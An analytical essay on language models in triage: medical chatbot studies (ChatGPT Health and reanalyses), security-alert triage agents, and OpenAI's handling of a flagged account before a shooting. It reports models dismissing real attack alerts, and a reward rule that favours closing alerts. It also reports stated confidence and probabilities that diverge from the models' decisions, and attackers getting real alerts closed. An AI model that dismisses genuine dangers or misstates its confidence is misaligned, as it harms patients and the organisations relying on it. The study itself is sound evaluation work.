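OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health advice to consumers, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 fields of medicine for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They presented each of the 60 versions in 16 ways, for a total of 960 queries, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance or transport (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026).

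The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors on the research team had graded the vignettes separately, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, and their grades agreed closely. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level, and the other half allowed either of two neighbouring levels.

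Of the responses with a single correct triage level, 64 were for patients who needed to go to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of these (51.6%), the tool instead advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The 51.6% figure comes from only two scenarios, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool missed the asthma emergency in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. Later in January, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool missed none of them in 128 responses. The miss rate across all six scenarios is 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the tool fails real patients, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. A referee also pointed out that the 16 variations made little difference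 to the advice, so the test contained far fewer than 960 independent trials.

The tool's explanations offer clues to how it reached its answers, though its stated reasons may not match what produced them. In the asthma case, the explanation identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, the tool named the condition correctly but recommended care outside hospital. It also gave a confidence score with each answer, but among answers to the same vignette, a higher score did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

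It also made the opposite mistake. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it told 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as make a doctor's appointment.

### Two ways to miss an emergency

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with respiratory failure to see a doctor tomorrow. It may have wrongly estimated the chance of an emergency at 2%. Or it may have estimated the chance at 60%, but would send him to hospital only at a higher probability. In the second case, it behaves as if a needless visit were at least 1.5 times as bad as a missed emergency.

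The two errors need different remedies. Better medical judgement would correct the 2%, but it would not help a model that already identifies the danger but applies the wrong priorities. A test that records only the final advice cannot distinguish the two errors.

In the Mount Sinai study, Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether a banner with a crisis helpline appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had thought of one. No threshold can explain this difference, because lowering a threshold adds patients in order of estimated risk, starting with the highest. If the patient at lower risk gets the banner more reliably, the software is either ranking the risks wrongly or responding to something other than risk.

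### Inferring a model's cost ratio

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of error. The four researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, gave the same vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations.

The researchers first asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency room now, yes or no. This prevented the model from adjusting one answer to fit the other.

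They then looked for the threshold that best explained the decisions. If a model refers nearly everyone to whom it gives a probability above 20%, and hardly anyone below that, its threshold is about 20% and its implied cost ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Real decisions are less tidy, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic model, in which the chance of a referral rises smoothly with the stated probability *p*. With *F* as the cost of a needless visit and *M* as the cost of a missed emergency, the standard form is

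$$P(\text{refer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[Mp - F(1-p)]}}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the average loss from not referring the patient minus the average loss from referring. When the two losses are equal, the model refers half the time, and *p* equals the action threshold. Fitting finds the values of *M* and *F* that make the observed decisions most likely. Only their ratio can be read as a priority, because their size also depends on how erratic the decisions are.

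None of this requires the correct answers. The doctors' grades are needed only for the next question, whether the model's probabilities were any good. If the model usually gives higher probabilities to real emergencies than to other cases, a suitable threshold will catch most of the emergencies. If it doesn't, changing the threshold will only trade missed emergencies for false alarms, or the reverse.

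The usual measure of this ability is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of emergencies caught against the share of non-emergencies referred needlessly.

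### Good ranking, poor calibration

The main analysis covered 576 of the 960 cases, leaving out the 384 for which the doctors had accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 24–48 hours. Of the 576, 64 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of these and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other 512. When the prompt stated no priorities, the other models that Yamin and colleagues compared with it caught 94–100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12–28% of the other cases.

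ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. With high reasoning, GPT-5-mini and three larger models had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in performance to the models' implicit preferences, not to their ability to recognise emergencies.

The scores are less conclusive than they look because the 64 emergencies came from only two scenarios. A second analysis used 1,248 cases, including the textbook emergencies, and counted borderline cases as emergencies. The same four models scored 0.88 to 0.94. This is better evidence that the models could rank patients, since the second analysis covered many more conditions.

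Their calibration was much worse. For most models, the stated probabilities did not match the share of patients who needed emergency care. The inferred cost ratio describes how a model acts on its own stated probabilities, which may differ greatly from the patients' real risks. For example, if a model refers only patients it rates above a 10% chance of an emergency, its inferred ratio is 9, which looks very cautious. But if half the patients it rates at 10% have an emergency, it is turning them away as if a missed emergency were about as bad as an unnecessary referral.

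That may help explain why ChatGPT Health's record placed it near the extreme where avoiding needless visits comes first. By contrast, the 18 configurations tested without instructions, which included GPT-5-mini, had inferred ratios that moderately to strongly favoured safety. Another possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's product had instructions and safeguards that the plain model lacked.

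A hospital can work around a model's poor calibration if the model ranks cases well. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the hospital's doctors grade a modest sample of local cases and choose a cost ratio. Software can then find the cut-off that would have given the lowest total cost on those cases. The best cut-off might be a stated probability of 5% for one model and 30% for another, even though the hospital's priorities are the same.

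### Telling the model what mistakes cost

Yamin and colleagues then stated in the prompt how serious a missed emergency was relative to a needless visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. At 10:1, a model should refer any patient whose probability of having an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. They inferred the ratio again from the new decisions and compared it with the one in the prompt.

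GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instruction closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed when they did not reason. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed in the right direction but not enough, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold instead of the costs gave similar results.

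When the prompt described a missed emergency as 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering the threshold alone would normally increase false alarms too. The prompt also instructed the model to minimise the expected cost using the probabilities, which may have helped. Li and Rui obtained a similar benefit when they asked GPT-4o to "compute" a probability.

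A hospital can learn more about how a model weighs missed emergencies by testing it on cases than by asking about its priorities. In an earlier study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout to report the relative costs they would use in four diagnosis tasks. The reported costs correctly predicted 24–58% of each model's decisions, while the costs inferred from its behaviour matched 61–82%.

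### What the reanalysis could not settle

Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce ChatGPT Health because the version that Mount Sinai tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or exact settings. Of the models in the reanalysis, GPT-5-mini made decisions most like the published ones, which supports using it as a stand-in. But the published record does not include ChatGPT Health's own probabilities of emergency, so the estimate of its threshold relies on another system's probabilities.

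The threshold does not explain the whole gap. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Changing the threshold moves a model along its ROC curve, but the tool's result lay below GPT-5-mini's curve. Yamin and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the tool did not apply consistent priorities from case to case. The discrepancy was much smaller in the larger set of cases.

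A more general doubt is whether a model's stated probability contains everything the model has worked out about a patient's illness. If it does, also knowing the model's decision should not help to predict the diagnosis. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same models and similar tasks, and found that it did help. On average, knowing the decision reduced the squared error by 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The stated probability therefore omits some of this information, though not much for the stronger models.

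A prompt that changes a model's probabilities can also change its priorities. In the earlier cost study, Yamin and colleagues gave the models accurate probabilities and found that the costs implied by their decisions also changed, with more weight on avoiding a delayed diagnosis.

### The effect of multiple choice

OpenAI objected to the design of the Mount Sinai test. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message. The test prompt required the tool to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more information.

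In March, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, measured the effect of the letters. They gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times with the four options and let them answer in their own words another 25 times. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | One of four letters | Own words |
|---|---|---|
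| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

These differences are large, but they come from one case that the researchers wrote with the help of language models. The pattern reversed when they used 16 of Mount Sinai's own prompts for each emergency, still with letters. GPT-5.2 sent every patient to the emergency department, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma cases and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis cases. The format matters, but its effect depends on the model and the wording. The study did not include ChatGPT Health.

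In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (May 2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues looked for the source of the effect inside three small open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They gave the models 60 vignettes, with and without the multiple-choice instructions, then trained simple classifiers to recognise emergencies from the models' internal activity. While a model was processing the patient's story, the classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.95 in both formats. Just before a multiple-choice answer, this fell to 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen, which is barely better than guessing.

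Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format probably has its effect when a model turns its assessment into an answer. This fits the idea that a model can detect an emergency and still give the wrong advice. However, the signal dropped about as far before a free-text answer, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the drop alone cannot explain why the two formats produce different advice.

Multiple choice also did not consistently make these models worse. Gemma 4B got 55% of cases right when it answered with a letter and 72% when it answered in its own words, but Gemma 12B did better with letters (82% versus 72%). Qwen scored 75% with letters and 68% in its own words, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemma 4B's extra errors with letters were also milder than those in the Mount Sinai study. It typically advised seeing a doctor in the next few weeks when the patient should have gone within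 24–48 hours. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues shuffled which letter stood for which advice, Gemma 4B's accuracy rose to 70%, close to its 72% in free text.

Forcing a choice is therefore not enough to cause missed emergencies, since the yes-or-no question in the July reanalysis also forced one and several models caught nearly every emergency. The option of seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours may be what matters. Suppose a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless hospital visit, but the appointment would prevent half the harm and is little burden itself. Wrongly choosing the appointment over the hospital then does only half as much harm as missing the emergency entirely, so the threshold for the emergency department rises from 1 in 11 (9%) to 1 in 6 (17%). With the same probabilities and weighting of harms, a model would send a patient with a 12% chance of an emergency to hospital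 under the yes-or-no question and to a doctor under the four-letter one. Part of the apparent effect of format may therefore be a sensible change of threshold.

Free text does not reproduce ordinary use either. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a model gave accurate triage advice on its own but was much less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some people left out important details or misunderstood the model's first reply.

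### The same model with fewer emergencies

In the main analysis, 64 of 576 cases were emergencies, a base rate of 11%. The rate is probably much lower among people who consult a chatbot about their health. A referee of the Mount Sinai study noted that most of these people would have less urgent questions, and that someone in an emergency is more likely to call an ambulance.

A model that catches 97% of emergencies and gives false alarms for 20% of other patients is typical of the better results in the reanalysis. In the test, it would refer 62 of the 64 emergencies and 102 of the 512 other cases, so about 38% of its referrals would be emergencies. If only 1% of 10,000 patients had an emergency, it would refer 97 of the 100 emergencies and 1,980 of the other patients, so only about 5% of its referrals would be emergencies.

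ChatGPT Health would do almost equally well by this measure. Its likelihood ratio was 4.8 (0.48 / 0.10) and the more sensitive model's is 4.85 (0.97 / 0.20), so at any base rate, almost the same share of their referrals would be real emergencies. The important difference is that ChatGPT Health missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, while the more sensitive model would miss two. The next table shows how many more false referrals come with catching the additional emergencies.

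| Base rate | Extra emergencies caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (576 patients) | 31 | 51 | 1.6 |
| 1% (10,000 patients) | 49 | 990 | 20 |

At the test's base rate, the more sensitive model is the better choice if a missed emergency is more than 1.6 times as bad as a needless visit. At a base rate of 1%, a missed emergency has to be more than 20 times as bad. Many people would put the ratio for respiratory failure well above 20, so they would still prefer the sensitive model, but the case for it is much weaker than at the test's base rate.

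The calculation assumes that the model's false-alarm rate is the same in ordinary use as in the test. It could well be lower, because many of the test patients needed to see a doctor fairly soon and were easy to mistake for emergencies. People with sore throats and harmless palpitations should trigger fewer false alarms.

If a hospital sets its referral cut-off using graded cases, 11% of which are emergencies, but only 1% of later patients have an emergency, it will send too many people to hospital for the way it weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, unless the model's probabilities fall to match. If the hospital counts a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a 38% chance of an emergency clearly justifies a referral, but a patient with a 5% chance should first be asked a few follow-up questions.

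## Security alert triage by language models

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computers for break-ins. The share of their alerts caused by a successful attack can be a thousand times smaller than the 11% of patients who had an emergency in the test of medical chatbots. Some centres receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, so analysts may be tempted to let a language model close the harmless ones.

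### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because attacks are rare, an intrusion detector is limited by its false-positive rate rather than its ability to recognise attacks. Axelsson's example was a small installation with a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000 records, or 1 in 50,000.

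With *d* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.00002\,d}{0.00002\,d + 0.99998\,f}.$$

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

As with the detector for a one-in-a-million event, the false-positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity.

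Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so the higher false-positive rate produces about 100 false alarms a day. One security officer could read that many, but Axelsson expected that an officer who found two real intrusions among 102 alarms would soon stop taking any of them seriously. Nobody had tested this in computer security at the time. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

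Axelsson's longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. A few detectors came close, but several had rates ten to a thousand times too high. Axelsson also noted that even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm, because intrusions are so rare. Likewise, when real attacks are rare, a language model's decisions to close alerts are almost always correct, even if the model is poor at detecting attacks.

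### What analysts count as a false alarm

Interviews suggest that Axelsson was right to worry about the officer. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. The paper opens with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection system had spotted the malware, and the company's analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. This was over-discounting, though we can't tell whether the staff in Minneapolis thought the alarm was false or had too many others to read.

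The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two kinds of alarm. Sometimes the detector is wrong and nothing suspicious has happened. More often, according to the analysts, the detector has correctly spotted something that turns out to have a legitimate explanation. They called this second kind benign triggers.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois, which logged 115 million of them between 2018 and 2022. Of the alerts, 49% were benign triggers, 27% came from failed attacks, 24% had no identifiable cause and about 0.01% came from successful attacks. The base rate therefore depends heavily on which alerts count as real. It is more than a quarter if failed attacks are included, but about 1 in 10,000 if only successful attacks count.

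Measured triage performance also depends on whether one counts alerts or attacks. The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in four years, of which Yang and colleagues could link five to surviving alerts. One attack accounted for 1,101 of those 1,154 alerts. An analyst could therefore have missed most of the alerts and still noticed all five attacks, or caught 95% of the alerts and noticed only one attack. Four of the 11 attacks apparently triggered no alert, so triage could not have found them.

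Benign triggers are the best argument for using a language model. A better detector would not remove them, because a hired security tester's scan may look exactly like an attacker's. Tests of this kind caused 38% of the benign triggers in Illinois. Telling the two apart requires local knowledge, such as who ordered the scan, which a model could search for in tickets and calendars. The model would not always find it, because the centre had not documented all of its benign triggers well.

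### Balanced tests and real prevalence

Language models can do very well in tests of this task. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave four models 50 alerts caused by attacks and 50 caused by harmless traffic. The models could examine a recording of the network traffic with standard tools, and had to classify each alert as a true or false positive. The last two columns below show the share of alerts classified as true positives that were real attacks in the test, and what that share would be if only one alert in 1,000 were real.

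| Model | Attacks confirmed (of 50) | Harmless alerts confirmed (of 50) | Real, in the test | Real, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 0 | 100% | unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 4 | 93% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 8 | 85% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 | 18 | 70% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 caught 96% of attacks and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 50 harmless alerts, too few to predict how it would do in a real centre. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, among 1,000 alerts with one attack, it would confirm an average of 0.96 real alerts and 60 harmless ones, so only 1.6% of the alerts it confirmed would be real. At the Illinois rate of one attack in 10,000 alerts, the share would be 0.16%.

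GPT-5's true false-positive rate may be far lower. It also rejected all 30 harmless alerts in a second set from Jajodia and colleagues. Pooling the two sets raises the worst-case share of confirmed alerts that are real from 1.6% to only about 2.5%. To establish that this share would be at least half at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, GPT-5 would need to reject about 3,000 harmless alerts without a mistake. Those alerts would also have to be varied, and the 50 in the first set came from a collection with only six kinds of harmless traffic.

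Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The second set had only five attacks among 35 alerts, so closing every alert without reading it would have scored 86%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

### Closing real attacks

A test set with many attacks is better suited to measuring misses. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a company with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day, based on what Google has published about its own systems. Canale added attacks, such as stolen credentials and insiders copying data, and harmless activity that resembled them. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts. A Gemini model then read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. The model could close the alert as benign.

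In one run, 114 alerts counted towards the results, 65 real and 49 false. Canale tried two models, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 4.

| | No model | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching analysts per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts showing part of an attack that the model closed (of 59) | – | 31 | 21 |
| Detected attacks left with no open alert (of 39) | – | 17 (44%) | 12 (31%) |

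Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for a third or more of the attacks that the software had found, so the first figure alone overstates their success. The last row matters most because an attack that raises three alerts is still visible if the model closes two of them.

The models' scepticism cannot be defended by saying that most alerts are false, because 57% of these alerts were real. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless review, closing an alert is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is below 9%. To get there from 57%, an analyst would need evidence about 13 times as probable for harmless activity as for an attack. Gemini 4 discounted the alerts too heavily. It closed 21 that showed it part of an attack and about 44 false ones, so nearly a third of these closures were wrong. It saved the analysts fewer than four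 false alarms for every attack it erased.

The cause is less clear, because Canale's network suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of 200 people. A model that assumed attacks were as rare as usual would have started from the wrong base rate even if it weighed the evidence well. If attacks were 100 times rarer and Gemini 4 behaved the same way, it would still erase 31% of them, but it would prevent about 370 false alarms for each attack it erased, which some companies might accept.

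Canale ruled out invention, the fault in the report about the Chinese ship, because the models never cited an event that was missing from the evidence. The models were given genuine signs of an attack and judged them harmless. A repeat run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so asking again would not have helped.

### Comparison with human analysts

An agent from Amazon Web Services made the opposite mistake more often. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) replayed attacks based on real incidents in a cloud environment and had the agent investigate. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) but treated 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%) as attacks.

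Begimher and colleagues estimated from operational records that experienced human analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The agent detects 97.1% and rejects 73.4%. Its verdict that a case is an attack is therefore about as informative as a person's, with a likelihood ratio of 3.7 compared with about 3.5 for the middle of the human range. Its dismissals are more informative, lowering the odds of an attack by a factor of about 25, compared with about 6 for a person's.

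This comparison is rough, because the people were working under time pressure on different cases, but there is little else to compare with. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security centre judged alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% correctly but could rarely give a correct justification.

About 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench were attacks. Begimher and colleagues consider the share of false alarms realistic, and it may be for cases that other staff or software have filtered before they reach incident responders. For unfiltered alerts it would be far too low. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1 in 275 of the alerts the agent escalated would be one. The benchmark's overall score doesn't reflect this, because it ignores how many alerts of each kind a centre receives. It gives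 the percentage of attacks detected nine times the weight of the percentage of false alarms rejected, so the weighting doesn't mean that one missed attack is nine times as bad as one false alarm.

The gap between the Amazon agent and Canale's models may be partly due to the agent's ability to search the logs for more evidence. When Canale gave Gemini 4 search tools, it filtered out nine attacks instead of 12, but let through almost three times as many false alarms.

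### Why investigations fail

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested a model with such access. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, of which 225 (18%) were real. The model could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alert. They compared five ways of organising the work, including a single quick pass, a majority vote of three investigations, and two methods in which the model checked its own answer. The quick pass performed best, but it still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

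Many of the misses followed a search that found nothing. With one of the methods, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The model apparently treated an empty result as evidence that there was no attack. Across all five methods, the model closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. The base rate was nearly the same, at 18%, so the empty searches had a likelihood ratio of about 1, as did Petrov's empty radar screen in the first minutes.

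Self-checking made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In most of the first method's reversals, the model found no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones. The model also did not search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a human analyst would see only the escalated ones. With four of the five methods, it found fewer records before closing an alert.

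Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these habits. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. A second challenges the conclusion without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or a sufficiently thorough search has found nothing. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated only 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

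The improvement in catching attacks seems to come mostly from how the first agent collects evidence and treats gaps in it. On a subset of 300 alerts, that agent alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same as the full system. The other two agents, the challenger and the judge, mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one.

The test was also easier than it looks because the base rate differed so much between detection rules. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. An analyst who escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which beats AIDA. The overall base rate of 18% was an average of 100% for those two rules and about 0.5% for the rest. Real centres could record what share of each rule's alerts have been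 real attacks and give the model that figure. They would rarely find a rule whose alerts are all attacks, because harmless visitors cause web-server errors too.

A second simulated attack was a somewhat harder test, with only 20 real alerts among 337. AIDA caught 19 and also escalated two harmless alerts. In the case it missed, the first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. All three agents relied on that incomplete search and agreed to close the alert.

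### Rewarding a model for closing alerts

A company might prefer to train a small model on its own past alerts. Canale tried this with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model that can run on one graphics processor. Canale first used supervised training, giving the model 1,208 alerts with the correct answers. Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote several answers to each alert, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

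Reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 27% to 16% when the test attacks were of types it had seen in training. Canale then repeated the training without ten of the attack types and tested the model on those ten. After supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of their alerts. After reinforcement learning, it did worse in all six runs, wrongly closing between 43% and 86%. When a second round of supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 13%.

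The scoring may explain why. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing a real attack cost 1 point. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was real and nothing if it was false. Leaving aside points for citing the right evidence, an alert that is real with probability *p* earns on average

$$\text{close: } (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p, \qquad \text{send to a person: } 0.5\,p.$$

Closing has the higher expected score when 1 − 2*p* is greater than 0.5*p*, that is, when *p* is below 0.4. So the scoring rewards the model for closing an alert that it thinks has a 39% chance of being an attack. An action threshold of 0.4 implies that a missed attack is only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review. Few security managers would choose that ratio, and whoever writes such a scoring rule may not notice that it sets one. The damage would be greatest for unfamiliar attacks, because a model is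 likely to give them low probabilities.

Canale presents this as a hypothesis but could not test it, because the trained models reported 90% confidence in every answer. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger should have lowered the threshold to about 15%, but the results were mixed. In two runs with the larger penalty, the model wrongly closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attack alerts, compared with 57% and 68% without it.

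Part of the reason is that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used, rescales the scores within each group of answers to the same alert. If a group contains only "close" and "send to a person", the worse answer gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty was 1 point or 5. The size of the penalty, meant to reflect how bad a missed attack is, then has no effect. The experiment was small, and only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contributed to the training, so another scoring rule or more data could well give a better result.

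### Limits on what a model may close

One can restrict which alerts the model decides rather than try to perfect its judgement. Canale's first version let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. This rule reduced the number of attacks Flash-Lite erased from 17 to 11, but raised false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

A more complete version worked much better. Rare and severe signals went straight to analysts, as did any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model triaged only the remaining alerts and could close one only at high confidence. Canale also improved the software that produced the alerts. Over three simulated periods, this software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would have seen 102 of these regardless of the model's output, so only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 and reduced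 false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

By the rule of three, losing none of 25 attacks is compatible with a true loss rate above 10%. In three further simulations, Gemini 4 did lose four attacks. Its judgement had not become reliable in the first three simulations either, since it closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Those attacks remained visible because the improved software spread the evidence over several people and machines, so each attack had at least one other alert. Attackers can also try to deceive the model. Some of Canale's simulated attempts got real alerts closed, though the complete system withstood them.

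A limit based on the model's own confidence is weak. It had no effect on the small trained models, which were 90% confident in every verdict. One of them erased 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. The risk score is a better basis because the detection software computes it separately, but it can only protect attacks that the software rates as serious. Canale had tuned the detection rules on some attack types and held others back. The complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types used for tuning and 17% of those held back.

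In a simulation, researchers can count the real attacks that a model dismisses. A real security centre will not know about them unless someone reads the alerts the model has closed. Checking a random sample of these is a sensible precaution, but by the rule of three, finding no attacks in 3,000 closed alerts shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 is real. If the model closes 25,000 alerts a day, up to 25 of them could be real attacks.

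## Threats of violence in chatbot conversations

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of conversations about violence, but had not told the police. In Canale's simulations, security models closed alerts about real attacks because they classified the evidence as harmless. People made the decision not to tell the police at OpenAI, and it isn't obvious that they made the same mistake.

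### The warning and the decision

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that systems that scan for misuse detected the suspect's account in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

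At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning from what it could see in June.

Outsiders can only partly check this. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the conversations, and the company refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that its reviewers recommended a referral and its leaders overruled them. Victims' families have also sued, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked a report, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has tested the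 province's claims. If they are true, the reviewers and leaders may have agreed on how dangerous the user was but disagreed about the downsides of a referral.

### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company sorts such cases. Software, including language models that reason before answering, scans conversations for signs of danger. Trained employees then read the flagged conversations in context and look for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

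The wording of this standard has barely changed since June 2025, but OpenAI now applies it more loosely and no longer requires a user to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June. That is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because everyone who reassessed the account knew what its owner had done.

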